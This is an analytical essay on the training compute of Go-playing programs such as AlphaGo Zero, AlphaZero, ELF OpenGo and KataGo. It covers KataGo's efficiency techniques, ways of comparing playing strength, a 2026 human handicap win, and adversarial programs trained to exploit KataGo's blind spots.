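Adjusting the network's weights, which is what people usually mean by training, took a tiny part of AlphaGo Zero's compute. In the 40-day run, DeepMind made 3.1 million updates using 2,048 positions each, or 6.3 billion positions. Learning from a position takes about three times as much arithmetic as evaluating it, because the program runs the network once and then works backwards through every layer to find how each weight should change. The updates therefore took about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.2% of the compute used in self-play.

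The imbalance arose because producing the visit shares for a position took 1,600 evaluations, while learning from them took the equivalent of three. The 29 million games contained around 5.8 billion positions, and the network learned from each about once on average.

AlphaZero and ELF OpenGo used most of their training chips to play games. AlphaZero had 5,000 TPUs playing and 64 updating the network, and ELF OpenGo had 2,000 GPUs playing and eight updating.

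Tian and colleagues found a limit to how far they could reduce compute by learning more from each game. They generated about 13 games for every update, and training suffered when the ratio fell well below ten, probably because the network began to memorise the games. The limit evidently depends on the system, since AlphaGo Zero managed with seven games per update and AlphaZero used 30. Using fewer playouts also reduces compute, but the results of a short search seldom differ much from the policy that guides it, so the network learns little from them.

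### What human games had saved

Records of human games pair positions with good moves, so a program can learn from them without using computer time to find those moves. Silver (2016) describes learning from expert moves as fast and efficient, with immediate feedback. A program that starts from random play has to use computer time on search to produce every example.

A test network that DeepMind trained on human games gives a rough estimate of how much more compute it took to learn without them. AlphaGo Zero overtook this network within 24 hours, a third of the way through its three-day run, so it needed at most 9 × 10^21 FLOP to reach the same level. The test network needed compute only for training updates, because its games already existed. If it went through about as many updates as AlphaGo Zero did in three days, they took around 7 × 10^19 FLOP. On that assumption, reaching that level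 without human games took up to about 100 times as much compute.

Silver and colleagues conclude that pure reinforcement learning takes just a few more hours than training on human data. That is fair as a comparison of elapsed time, but it leaves out the compute used by the more than a thousand chips that were playing Go during those hours.

Starting without human games accounts for little of AlphaGo Zero's total training compute. It took 9 × 10^21 FLOP to catch up, about 3% of the 40-day run. AlphaGo Master did start from human games, and its training still used more than 10^23 FLOP. Both programs needed so much compute because they used search to improve far beyond the level that imitation could reach.

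### AlphaZero and ELF OpenGo

The next full-scale runs also took a lot of compute. Wu puts AlphaZero's main Go run at about 41 TPU-years, or three days on 5,000 chips. The run in DeepMind's December 2017 preprint lasted only 34 hours, or about 19 TPU-years, so Wu may have been counting a longer run.

| Run | Chips playing games | Chip-hours | FLOP in self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, three days | about 1,600 TPUs (estimate) | 115,000 | 2.7 × 10^22 |
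| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | about 1,400 TPUs (estimate) | 1.4 million | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| AlphaZero, 34 hours | 5,000 TPUs | 170,000 | 5.7 × 10^22 |
| ELF OpenGo, to its final model | 2,000 V100 GPUs | 650,000 | 9 × 10^22 |

AlphaZero surpassed AlphaGo Lee after eight hours of training, while AlphaGo Zero took 36. This more than fourfold speedup came mainly from using more hardware. AlphaZero's eight hours on 5,000 TPUs amount to 40,000 TPU-hours, compared with about 57,000 for AlphaGo Zero. The two systems used almost the same amount of compute, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP each, because AlphaZero used half as many playouts per move but played many more games.

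Tian and colleagues got a very different result when they compared the two training methods on equal hardware. They trained two small networks for 12 hours, and the one trained by AlphaZero's method beat the other 100–0. In their version of AlphaGo Zero's method, machines discarded unfinished games whenever a new network arrived, and training paused until there were enough new games. AlphaZero's method removed the waiting and produced over five times as many games. DeepMind's own AlphaGo Zero system already ran self-play, testing and updating in parallel, so it probably had much less idle time to eliminate.

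ELF OpenGo's main run lasted 16 days and produced about 20 million games. Facebook took its final model from before the end of the run, so Wu counts 13 to 14 days on 2,000 GPUs, or about 74 GPU-years. The network had 20 blocks, the same as AlphaZero's, and the search used 1,600 playouts per move. Each V100 GPU made about one move per second, compared with 2.5 for a TPU, even with 32 self-play programs sharing the GPU so that it could evaluate many positions together.

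ELF OpenGo reached superhuman strength after nine days, or about 49 GPU-years, though Tian and colleagues thought that half as many updates might have given similar results. KataGo passed ELF OpenGo's final model with 1.4 GPU-years on the same type of GPU, but part of that difference may be because ELF OpenGo's run was not especially efficient.

### Moving compute from play to training

Some of the training compute replaced compute used during play. As the policy network learns to match the results of long searches, a single evaluation can find moves that once took many evaluations to find. AlphaGo Zero's network, without any search, could therefore play nearly as well as AlphaGo Fan.

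*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the exchange rate in the game of Hex. Two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Hex has simple rules and works on a board of any size, so one person could complete hundreds of training runs on rented graphics cards.

Jones trained about 200 networks with his own fast version of AlphaZero, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had them play each other, 1,024 games per pair, about 700 million games in total. The strongest snapshots also played MoHex, a program that plays perfectly at these board sizes, so he could set perfect play at an Elo rating of zero. Training took about 500 GPU-hours and the evaluation games about 100.

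For each amount of training compute, Jones took the best rating any snapshot achieved. Between random and perfect play, ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points, regardless of board size. Doubling the compute added about 150 points, enough to win roughly two games in three.

Up to this point every program had searched 64 positions per move. Jones then took snapshots trained on the 9 × 9 board and varied the search from one position to 512. Comparing programs of equal strength, he found that ten times more training compute could replace about 15 times as much playing compute. As a formula, for a fixed strength,

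playing compute ∝ 1 / (training compute)^1.18

since 10^1.18 is about 15. A program that needs to search 225 positions per move could drop to 15 with ten times as much training, and to one with 100 times as much. There the exchange stops, because a program has to evaluate at least one position to choose a move.

Jones had thought of playing as needing much less compute than training, so he was surprised that one kind of compute could so easily replace the other. He explains that a search has to improve the choice in only one position, while training has to improve choices across all the positions that might come up. The amounts of compute are therefore very different, even though one can replace the other at a steady ratio.

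In a match with two hours per player, AlphaGo Lee's 48 chips used up to 96 TPU-hours and AlphaGo Zero's four used up to eight. At a saving of 88 TPU-hours per game, it takes about 1,300 games to make up for the compute used in the three-day training run. The training run therefore saves a lot of compute overall for a program that thousands of people use, but not for one that plays only a handful of exhibition matches.

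### Does the Hex rate apply to Go?

Nobody has published a similar measurement for Go. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros found that strength also rises predictably with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago. Their work supports Jones's first result but does not test how training compute trades off against compute used during play. Go is also a far larger game. Jones's biggest runs used about 10^17 FLOP, and AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run used three million times as much.

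ELF OpenGo provides some evidence about the compute used during play. Doubling one player's playouts gained that player about 200 Elo points on average. Jones's figures imply about 130 points per doubling in Hex, so the returns to search may be higher in Go. The gains in Go were also uneven. With White, the player with the larger search won 80 to 90% of games at every level tested, from 800 playouts up to 25,600. With Black, its advantage shrank as playouts increased, until it won little more than half. If extra search stops helping one side, a single exchange rate is unlikely to hold across the whole range.

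At the rate Jones found in Hex, cutting playing compute to a twelfth would take about eight times as much training. I would not conclude much from how close this is to the twelvefold rise in Jang's table, because Jones compared programs of equal strength that had learned by the same method, while AlphaGo Zero was much stronger than AlphaGo Lee and learned differently. In DeepMind's test of four networks, the new design also added about 1,200 Elo points without any extra games. Part of the fall in playing compute must therefore have come from more training and part from better design. Working out the shares would require a reliable figure for AlphaGo Lee's training, which DeepMind has never published.

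## How KataGo cut the cost of self-play

In June 2019 David Wu's program KataGo overtook the final model of ELF OpenGo after 19 days of training on at most 28 V100 GPUs. Facebook had used 2,000 V100s for ELF OpenGo. Wu used about 27 on average, for a total of 1.4 GPU-years, compared with 74 for ELF OpenGo. As in the earlier projects, most of the GPUs played games. Wu used 16 for this during the first two days and 24 after that. Two more tested new networks against the current one, and one or two did the training.

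Each of KataGo's self-play games took much less compute than AlphaGo Zero's. KataGo played nearly as many games, 4.2 million compared with 4.9 million in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. Its updates also used a similar number of positions per game, about 230 compared with about 220 in AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run.

One reason is that Wu began with a small network and enlarged it as the program improved.

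| Blocks × filters | Played until | Games so far | Cost per evaluation | Elo relative to ELF OpenGo | Rough level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 96 | Day 0.75 | 0.4 million | 0.04 | −1,276 | Strong or top amateur |
| 10 × 128 | Day 1.75 | 1.0 million | 0.13 | −850 | Strong professional |
| 15 × 192 | Day 7.5 | 2.5 million | 0.42 | −329 | Superhuman |
| 20 × 256 | Day 19 | 4.2 million | 1 | +76 | Superhuman |

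The compute figures are relative to the largest network, which is the same size as ELF OpenGo's. One evaluation takes compute roughly proportional to b × c², where b is the number of blocks and c the number of filters. By this measure, the last network needed 24 times as much compute per evaluation as the first.

While a small network was still playing, Wu trained the next size up on the same games, and switched to it once its average loss had caught up with the smaller network's. The larger network therefore never had to play random games of its own. Leela Zero's network had grown in a similar way. Judging by the pace of self-play in the last 11 days, playing the whole run with the 20-block network would have taken about a third more GPU time.

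The rest of the saving came from changes to the search, the network and the training targets. Wu tested six of them separately.

### More finished games from the same compute

A Go network's policy output gets a new training target at every move, while its value output gets only a single win or loss for the whole game. That result is also noisy, because one late blunder can reverse it.

The value output would learn best from many games with few playouts per move. The moves would be a little worse, but that does limited harm; AlphaGo Fan's value network had learned from games played without any search. The policy needs more playouts per move, because it learns little from short searches. In informal tests cited by Wu, a Leela Zero contributor found that the best number for the policy was not far from AlphaZero's 800 playouts per move. So any fixed number of playouts wastes compute on one output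 or the other.

Wu's solution, playout cap randomization, randomly varies the size of the search on each turn. On a quarter of turns KataGo runs a full search, which stops when the tree reaches N positions. On the other turns it runs a fast search with a much lower limit, n. Only the full searches supply training examples. For the first two days N was 600 and n was 100, and later they rose to 1,000 and 200. The fast searches leave out the random noise that self-play programs use to explore, which makes their moves as strong as possible for a short search.

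With the first settings, the average turn takes

0.25 × 600 + 0.75 × 100 = 225 playouts

A game on the full-sized board often exceeds 250 moves, according to *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026). Suppose every game lasts exactly 250, and there is enough compute for 15 million playouts:

| Playouts per turn | Finished games | Policy examples | Playouts behind each example |
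|---|---|---|---|
| Always 600 | 100 | 25,000 | 600 |
| 600 on a quarter of turns, 100 on the rest | 267 | 16,700 | 600 |
| Always 225 | 267 | 66,700 | 225 |

Compared with a full search on every turn, randomization produces 2.7 times as many game results but a third fewer policy examples. A fixed limit of 225 playouts would produce as many results, but every policy example would then come from a short search.

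### Exploring moves without learning them

Self-play programs have to try moves that the policy underrates, or they will never discover that those moves are good. Like AlphaZero, KataGo mixes random noise into the policy for the current position, three parts policy to one part noise. In informal tests, Wu noticed that this often failed because the noise would lead the search to a good move, but the first evaluation would be poor and the search would not return to that move.

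KataGo therefore guarantees a minimum number of playouts to every move that the search has tried at least once:

minimum = √(2 × P × total N)

P is the move's probability after noise is added, and total N is the number of playouts so far. A move with P = 0.03 gets at least 6 playouts out of 600. The minimum grows only with the square root of total N, so a bad move's share of the playouts shrinks towards zero as the search continues.

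Most moves that the noise brings up really are bad, which creates a second problem. The policy is trained to match each move's share of the visits, so the network would learn to give these moves some probability. AlphaZero has the same problem in a milder form. KataGo avoids it by pruning the training target after the search. It removes forced playouts from every move except the most visited one, as long as the move's PUCT score stays below that of the most visited move. It then drops any move left with only one playout.

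For example, suppose a search makes 600 playouts (the figures here are invented). The best move has P = 0.50, 500 visits and an average value of 0.10, so its PUCT score is about 0.13. Another move has P = 0.03 and an average value of −0.30 after its six forced playouts. With five of those removed, its score would be 0.10, still below 0.13, so the search would not have chosen it those five times under the ordinary formula. KataGo removes the five, drops the one that remains, and trains the policy as if the search had never visited the move.

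If the extra playouts had instead shown the move to be worth 0.08, the ordinary formula would then have given it about 17 visits. Pruning would have removed none of them, and the policy would have learned to give the move more weight.

Wu considers the separation more important than this particular formula. AlphaZero uses the same visit shares to explore moves and to train the policy network, and there is no reason the best shares for one purpose should also be best for the other.

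### Information from the whole board

Convolutional layers pass information only to nearby points, so in KataGo's first network a stone could affect the calculation at most 14 points away. In the larger networks, information can reach the opposite edge of the board, but only by passing through many layers.

KataGo uses global pooling as a shortcut for passing information across the board. At two or three places in the network, it computes three numbers for each of some of the filters: the mean of the filter's outputs over the whole board, that mean scaled by the board's width, and the maximum. In the 20-block network, this turns 64 filters into 192 numbers. One small layer converts those numbers into adjustments, which the network adds to the outputs of the other 192 filters at every point. The layer needs about 37,000 multiplications, compared with 213 million for an ordinary layer of that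 network, so the shortcut adds very little computation.

To choose a move in one part of the board, a Go network needs information about the rest. In a ko, two players could capture and recapture a single stone forever, so the rules forbid taking it back at once. A player who wants to retake it first makes a threat somewhere else that the opponent has to answer. The right move in one corner can therefore depend on threats in the other three. Wu also points out that strong players choose simple moves when they are ahead and complicated ones when they are behind, in Go and many other strategy games. A network needs to take the whole board into account to do the same.

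In tests on the first version of KataGo, Wu found that the program learned slightly faster without global pooling at the very beginning but fell behind later.

### Predicting more than the winner

KataGo's network also learns to predict several things that it doesn't need for choosing a move. The simplest is the opponent's reply. An extra policy output tries to match the visit shares that the search will produce on the following turn, which adds a term to the loss:

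−0.15 × Σ π_opp(a) log p_opp(a)

The sum has the same form as the ordinary policy term, but a smaller weight. KataGo ignores this output in play, but training on it should make the training games harder to memorise, as should combining policy and value in one network. Facebook's earlier program Darkforest had used the idea to learn from human games, and Wu believes KataGo was the first to apply it to self-play.

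Predicting the owner of each point and the winning margin helps make up for the shortage of game results. If Black loses because White captures a corner group that the network had predicted would survive, the result alone shows only that the network's evaluation was wrong. The network may need many similar games to trace the error to the corner. An ownership target gives it 361 labels for the same game, one for each point on the board. Most of them match its predictions, and the large errors are all in the corner.

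The ownership term in the loss is

−(1.5 / b²) × Σ o log ô

Here b is the width of the board, so dividing by b² averages over the points. The sum runs over every point and both players. The label o is 1 for the player who owns the point at the end of the game and 0 for the other, and ô is the network's prediction of o.

For the score, the network assigns a probability to every possible winning margin. Two terms in the loss then measure how good the prediction was. The first depends only on the probability of the exact margin, so a network that is certain of the wrong answer gets no credit for being close. The second compares running totals of the probabilities:

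0.02 × Σ over x (Σ over y < x of [p(y) − p̂(y)])²

If the network is certain of a margin that is 2 points off, the outer sum is 2, and if the margin is 40 points off, the sum is 40. This term therefore moves the prediction closer to the actual score even when the prediction isn't exact.

In Wu's tests, such targets kept helping up to roughly professional strength. This is surprising, because a program that strong must have learned long before that the player with more of the board wins. Wu suggests that, in general, when a result is the sum of smaller events, or depends closely on them, a network should learn faster by predicting those events too.

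These targets require finished games, so KataGo never resigns in self-play. Once the losing side's estimated chance of winning has stayed below 5% for five turns in a row, KataGo shortens its searches and records fewer of the positions. Playing on this way takes only slightly more compute than resigning, and it removes the risk of recording a loss for a player who could have won.

### Go knowledge in the inputs

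AlphaZero's network receives the positions of the stones, the recent moves and whose turn it is. KataGo's receives 18 maps of the board and 10 numbers, some of which contain facts that a short handwritten procedure can work out. Some maps mark groups with only one, two or three liberties (the adjacent empty points that an opponent has to fill to capture a group). Others mark areas that provably belong to one player, however many moves in a row the other player makes.

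The ladder maps may be the most useful of these inputs to a small network. In a ladder, one player threatens to capture a group on every move, and the other has only one way to escape each time. The chase can run diagonally across the entire board, and a single stone in its path determines whether the group escapes. Without the maps, a network has to work through dozens of forced moves within its layers. A simple search can find the result because each side has almost no choice of moves.

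Two small rules about passing also shorten the end of the game. These additions give KataGo knowledge that AlphaZero had to learn for itself, but they include no human games or advice on strategy.

### What each technique contributed

Wu tested the techniques by ablation, training versions of KataGo for about two days each with one technique removed and the rest unchanged. He rated snapshots of these versions and of the main run from about 147,000 games between them.

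| Technique removed | Elo after about two days | Extra training factor | Specific to Go? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,329 | 1.00 | – |
| Playout cap randomization | 1,242 | 1.37 | No |
| Forced playouts and pruning | 1,276 | 1.25 | No |
| Global pooling | 1,153 | 1.60 | No |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1,255 | 1.30 | No |
| Predicting ownership and score | 1,139 | 1.65 | Yes |
| Go-specific inputs and passing rules | 1,168 | 1.55 | Yes |

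The factor is how much more training the reduced version needed to reach a given strength. Without global pooling, for example, KataGo was rated 1,153 after the equivalent of 2.5 billion evaluations by the 20-block network. The full version had reached that rating with 1.6 times less compute. Ratings at this stage were rising by roughly 165 to 260 points for each doubling of compute, so a modest loss of efficiency produced a large gap in Elo.

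Multiplying the factors gives an estimate of the combined effect:

- General techniques: 1.37 × 1.25 × 1.60 × 1.30 = 3.6
- Go-specific techniques: 1.65 × 1.55 = 2.6
- All six: 3.6 × 2.6 = 9.1

More than half of the improvement, on a multiplicative scale, therefore came from methods that contain no knowledge of Go. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) takes KataGo as its closest model but cautions that the usefulness of these methods depends on the game. Finishing more long games of Go may require a different division of compute than searching more chess positions. However, Wu's rule about predicting the parts of a result could carry over to games that have no concept of "ownership".

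Multiplying the factors assumes that each technique would help just as much without the others, which is doubtful here. Playout cap randomization and the ownership target both make up for the shortage of game results, so when Wu removed one, the other still partly made up for it. Removing both could have a larger effect than 1.37 × 1.65, in which case 9.1 is too low. Other pairs of techniques may depend on each other, which would make 9.1 too high. Wu's ablations did not include a version with all six techniques removed, which would have measured their combined effect.

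The factors also depend on how well Wu set up the reduced version. In the first version of the paper, he replaced playout cap randomization with fixed limits of 200 and 600 playouts and reported a "massive drop" in efficiency. For the final version, he tried five fixed limits from 100 to 600, and the best needed only 1.37 times as much training as playout cap randomization.

### How Wu arrived at 50-fold and 10-fold

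The comparison with ELF OpenGo can be made in GPU time, since both projects used V100s: 74 GPU-years divided by 1.4 is 53. But this ratio includes differences in how efficiently each program used its chips. Wu therefore also counted network evaluations, which he calls queries, and weighted each one by the size of the network:

cost = Σ queries × (b × c²) / (20 × 256²)

The unit of computation is one evaluation by a 20-block, 256-filter network. He had exact counts for KataGo. For ELF OpenGo, he estimated the number of moves from a sample of its published games, multiplied it by 1,600 playouts, and subtracted 20% for positions the program had already evaluated and stored. He then rated snapshots of KataGo, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero in about 21,000 games at 1,600 playouts per move, and compared how much computation each program had needed to reach the same strength. KataGo again needed about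 one-fiftieth as much as ELF OpenGo.

Most of this ratio can be reconstructed from the published settings. If ELF OpenGo played at a steady rate, it had played about 17 million games by its final model.

| | ELF OpenGo | KataGo | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 17 million | 4.2 million | 4.0 |
| Playouts per move that needed an evaluation | 1,280 | about 360 | 3.6 |
| Average cost per evaluation | 1 | 0.63 | 1.6 |
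| Product | | | 23 |

The remaining factor of about two has several likely sources. At least half of KataGo's games were on boards smaller than 19 × 19, which take fewer moves to fill. KataGo also shortened its searches once a game was decided. The figure of 360 is an upper limit, because KataGo reused stored evaluations and Wu's count leaves out the repeats.

The weighting by b × c² is crude, as Wu acknowledges. It ignores CPUs, the training updates and the fact that small networks use a GPU less efficiently. By the formula, the 20-block network takes 2.4 times as much compute as the 15-block one, but KataGo gathered training examples only about 1.7 times as fast with the smaller network. Since the count in GPU-years gives nearly the same answer, this error can't be large enough to overturn the result. "About 50" is a fair description. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022)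 overstates KataGo's gain over ELF OpenGo and other earlier work as "several orders of magnitude", since a factor of 50 is less than two orders of magnitude.

Leela Zero is harder to compare. Volunteers had been running it for more than a year, its settings changed along the way, and some of its data were no longer online, so Wu had to fill gaps by interpolation. His estimate is that KataGo was about 10 times as efficient. Several known problems with the comparison favour Leela Zero, so the true advantage was probably larger:

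- After Facebook released ELF OpenGo in May 2018, Leela Zero also trained on games generated with its networks, and Wu did not count their cost.
- Its later networks had 40 blocks, twice as many as KataGo's. Equal playouts gave them twice the compute in the test games.
- Its slow pace let new networks take over before many games had gone out of date, while ELF OpenGo and KataGo had only weeks.

However, bugs slowed the first 10 to 15% of Leela Zero's run, so KataGo's advantage at amateur level looks larger than it is.

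### From 5-fold to 10-fold in four months

The first version of Wu's paper, in February 2019, made a much smaller claim. It described a run of one week on up to 35 V100s, which ended with a 15-block network at about the level of a strong professional. Wu compared it only with Leela Zero, using the same weighted count of evaluations:

| Approximate level | Leela Zero, billions of evaluations | KataGo, billions of evaluations | Ratio |
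|---|---|---|---|
| Strong club player | 46 | 0.56 | 82 |
| Top amateur | 85 | 2.5 | 34 |
| Strong professional or better | 157 | 30 | 5 |

The first clearly superhuman version of Leela Zero in this comparison took 346 billion evaluations and 8.7 million games. At the rate used earlier for a 20-block network, that is about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, half of what AlphaGo Zero needed to overtake AlphaGo Lee.

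KataGo's advantage over Leela Zero shrank from 82-fold to 5-fold as KataGo became stronger. Leela Zero's early bugs explain part of the first figure, but if the trend had continued, KataGo's methods would have sped up training to amateur strength but helped little beyond it. Wu warned that some of them might need to be changed or removed late in a longer run. Perhaps the policy would eventually need a full search on every turn, or the extra targets would use capacity that a strong network needs for choosing moves.

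The longer run in May and June went much better than the trend suggested. It passed the February program after three and a half days, with fewer GPUs, and was still about ten times as efficient as Leela Zero at a much higher level of play. The February program already used playout cap randomization, forced playouts, global pooling, the extra targets and the Go-specific inputs, so these ideas alone can't explain the improvement. On Jane Street's blog, Wu attributed it to "major bugfixes and minor optimizations". KataGo's project page mentions further improvements and "much-improved hyperparameters", the settings a developer chooses before training, such as how fast the weights change.

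In veikko's forum thread *A new run of KataGo released*, Wu estimated that the new run learned twice as fast as the old one. Doubling a 5-fold advantage gives 10-fold, which agrees with the later comparison, although the two figures refer to different strengths. The estimated twofold gain from corrections and settings is larger than the measured gain from any single technique.

### The gap between 9 and 50

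If the six techniques together made KataGo about 9 times as efficient, they leave a factor of 5.5 in its 50-fold advantage over ELF OpenGo unexplained. Wu offers two explanations: the ablations were too short to show the techniques' full effect, and the systems differed in infrastructure and implementation.

The individual speedup factors plausibly grew during the main run, which was almost ten times as long as the ablation runs. Global pooling, forced playouts with pruning, and predicting the opponent's reply all helped little at the start of the ablations and more towards the end. The growth would not have to be large. If each of the six factors were a third larger by day 19, their product would be about 50.

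Infrastructure can explain less of the difference than it first seems to, because the weighted count of evaluations excludes the speed of the chips and the code yet gives the same ratio as GPU time. The remaining difference is in how much each system learned from an evaluation. With 2,000 GPUs playing at once, many games are always in progress, and many finish after a newer network has replaced the one that started them. KataGo's 24 GPUs had fewer games in progress.

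Some of the gap also comes from choices that the ablations did not test. Every reduced version of KataGo still started with a small network, which saved about a quarter of the GPU time. When Wu removed playout cap randomization, he replaced it with at most 600 playouts per move, while ELF OpenGo used 1,600. The factor of 1.37 therefore measures the gain over a well-chosen fixed limit. It excludes whatever ELF OpenGo lost by searching so long on every move.

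ELF OpenGo was also a first full-scale attempt, and its developers had to work out much of AlphaZero's method for themselves. Tian and colleagues suspected that half as many updates might have been enough to reach superhuman strength. If the same held for the final model, multiplying 9.1 for the six techniques, 1.35 for the growing network and 2 for the unnecessary updates would explain a factor of about 25. The total would reach 50 if each technique's factor were only 12% larger than the ablations showed.

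The gap could also be divided in other ways that give the same total. A direct test would be to train KataGo's own code without any of the six techniques until it matched ELF OpenGo. If the techniques together reduce the compute needed by a factor of 9 to 50, that run would take about 13 to 70 GPU-years. Even the low end would take almost six months on the 28 GPUs Wu had available.

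## When two programs count as equally strong

An efficiency gain is the ratio of the compute two programs need to reach the same strength, so any error in measuring strength also affects the ratio. A program's measured strength depends on how much search each side gets and on which opponents it plays.

### Equal playouts and equal time

Wu tested KataGo's final 2019 network against ELF OpenGo's in three matches of 400 games, all on a single V100 GPU.

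| Setting | KataGo's wins | KataGo's lead in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 playouts per move for each side | 239 | 69 ± 36 |
| 9 seconds per move, ELF OpenGo in batches of 16 | 246 | 81 ± 36 |
| 7.5 seconds per move, ELF OpenGo in batches of 32 | 254 | 96 ± 37 |

In the two timed matches, ELF OpenGo searched 16,000 playouts per move. That took nine seconds in batches of 16 and 7.5 seconds in batches of 32, and Wu gave KataGo the same time. KataGo was stronger in all three settings. Its lead grew from one match to the next, but the error margins (two standard deviations) overlap so much that the increase may be due to chance. The two networks are the same size, so equal playouts and equal time should give similar results.

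The choice matters more with Leela Zero, whose later networks took twice as much compute per playout. To equalise the time, KataGo would need 3,200 playouts against Leela Zero's 1,600. The effect on the efficiency factor can be estimated in three steps:

- *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, by Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, estimates that KataGo's 2019 network gains 834 points between 1,600 and 80,000 playouts. That is 148 points per doubling.
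- Between day 7.5 and day 19 of training, KataGo gained 405 points while its total self-play compute grew about 3.5-fold. That is roughly 225 points per doubling.
- The extra playouts are therefore worth 2^(148/225), or about 1.6 times as much training.

KataGo's tenfold advantage over Leela Zero at equal playouts becomes about 16-fold at equal time.

By the same conversion, KataGo's lead of 69 to 96 points over ELF OpenGo corresponds to 1.2 to 1.3 times as much training. The 50-fold figure counts KataGo's whole run, so it may slightly understate the gain at equal strength. The correction would be smaller if KataGo only overtook ELF OpenGo after day 17.5, when Wu reduced the learning rate to make the final network as strong as possible.

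### Ratings from different opponents

Elo ratings from separate groups of opponents can't be compared directly. After about two days of training, KataGo had a rating of 1,329 in Wu's ablation games, and around the same time it was some 850 points below ELF OpenGo in his other set of games. The two scales have different zero points, and Wu warns readers not to mix them.

Linking two rating scales through a shared opponent is possible but unreliable. Wang and colleagues tried to place a copy of AlphaZero, searching 800 playouts per move, on a rating list of human professionals. The copy had never played a human or KataGo, but it had played two older programs, Pachi and GNU Go, whose approximate human ranks were known.

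| Link to the human scale | Estimated rating | Level in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Pachi, 10,000 playouts | 3,813 | Just below the world's top player (3,845) |
| Pachi, 100,000 playouts | 3,419 | Top 100 |
| GNU Go | 3,174 | Top 300 |

The estimates for the same program differ by 639 points. At 148 points per doubling of playing compute, that is a 20-fold difference. The rating gaps between the programs are too large to measure well. AlphaZero's copy was 1,868 points above the weaker Pachi, so by the Elo formula Pachi would win one game in about 47,000.

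### KataGo and AlphaGo never met

KataGo has never played AlphaGo Lee or AlphaGo Zero, so any comparison has to go through human players.

Wang and colleagues compare KataGo with humans through ELF OpenGo, whose 2018 version beat top professionals 20–0 at 80,000 playouts per move. They assume that this version would beat the best human at least 90% of the time, which puts it about 400 Elo points above the top player of 2022. They add 150 points for ELF OpenGo's final version. KataGo's 2019 network was slightly stronger than that final version at 1,600 playouts, and they assume the same is true at 80,000.

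| Program | Evidence | Estimated lead over a top human |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | 240 |
| AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | About 760 points above AlphaGo Lee in DeepMind's ratings | 1,000 |
| KataGo, 2019, at 80,000 playouts | ELF OpenGo's 20–0 record and KataGo's results against ELF OpenGo | 550 or more |

Taken at face value, this means KataGo was stronger than AlphaGo Lee. It doesn't show whether KataGo was stronger than AlphaGo Zero, because a perfect record gives only a minimum for the true lead. Wu wrote in 2020 that KataGo was very likely much stronger than AlphaGo Lee and probably stronger than AlphaGo Zero.

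Both comparisons with human players are weak. Winning 20 games out of 20 supports a win rate of at least 83%, not 90%. The AlphaGo Lee estimate depends on five games, which are consistent with a true win rate against Lee Sedol anywhere from 28% to over 99%. The comparisons also use different "top humans", since Lee Sedol in 2016 was not the top player of 2022. The 50-fold and 10-fold figures are more secure than any factor relative to AlphaGo Lee or AlphaGo Zero can be, because KataGo played ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero directly.

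### Shin Jin-seo's two stones

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match against KataGo in Seoul. He had a two-stone handicap, so he started with two black stones already on the board. *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026) reports that Shin lost the first game and won the next two, the last by 11.5 points. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) reports that his win in the second game was the first by any professional against KataGo in an official game.

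Shin Jin-seo won his series against KataGo with a substantial handicap, which PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* leaves out of its headline. The handicap was two stones, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not think during his turns. In the second game, he chose a long, well-studied opening sequence that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that he had an estimated 99% chance of winning at the start of the deciding game. He had lost the first game with the same handicap, so KataGo is still well ahead of him on even terms.

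The match revived the question of how today's best humans compare with AlphaGo Lee. Rating estimates that circulated among Go players afterwards put Shin at 3,060 and AlphaGo Lee at 3,040, on a different scale from DeepMind's. Silver's remark that AlphaGo Master could give AlphaGo Lee three stones offers some indirect support for ranking Shin higher. If the 2026 KataGo is at least as strong as AlphaGo Master, then Shin used a two-stone handicap to beat a program that AlphaGo Lee could not have beaten even with three stones.

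However, three games are too few to estimate a win rate reliably, the time limits favoured Shin, and self-play may have inflated the three-stone gap. Shin is plausibly about as strong as AlphaGo Lee, but the evidence is weak. If he is, then the best human is stronger now than in 2016, and two programs that each surpassed the best human in different years need not be equally strong.

### A program that beats KataGo and loses to novices

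These comparisons all assume that strength is roughly transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C. Wang and colleagues found an exception by training programs, which they call adversaries, solely to beat one fixed version of KataGo, the strongest available in mid-2022.

An adversary starts from random weights and has a small network, with 6 blocks of 96 filters. It plays against KataGo and learns only from its own moves. In ordinary self-play, a program's search predicts the opponent's moves with the program's own network. The adversary's search instead predicts KataGo's replies with KataGo's network, which requires access to the network's outputs but not its weights. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo without search. It moved on to stronger versions as the adversary improved, and finally to the 2022 version with up to 131,072 playouts per move.

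The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search by exploiting the scoring rules. It left a few stones inside KataGo's territory. Human players would agree that such stones were dead and remove them, but under the computer rules they stop the area from counting. KataGo predicted a win and passed, and the adversary then passed too and won on points. The researchers blocked this with a rule against early passing and trained a second adversary, which exploited a deeper weakness.

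The second adversary builds a small group, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the group inside, a move an amateur would easily find. But its network evaluates the ring as safe, and often gives KataGo more than a 99% chance of winning until one move before the adversary captures the ring.

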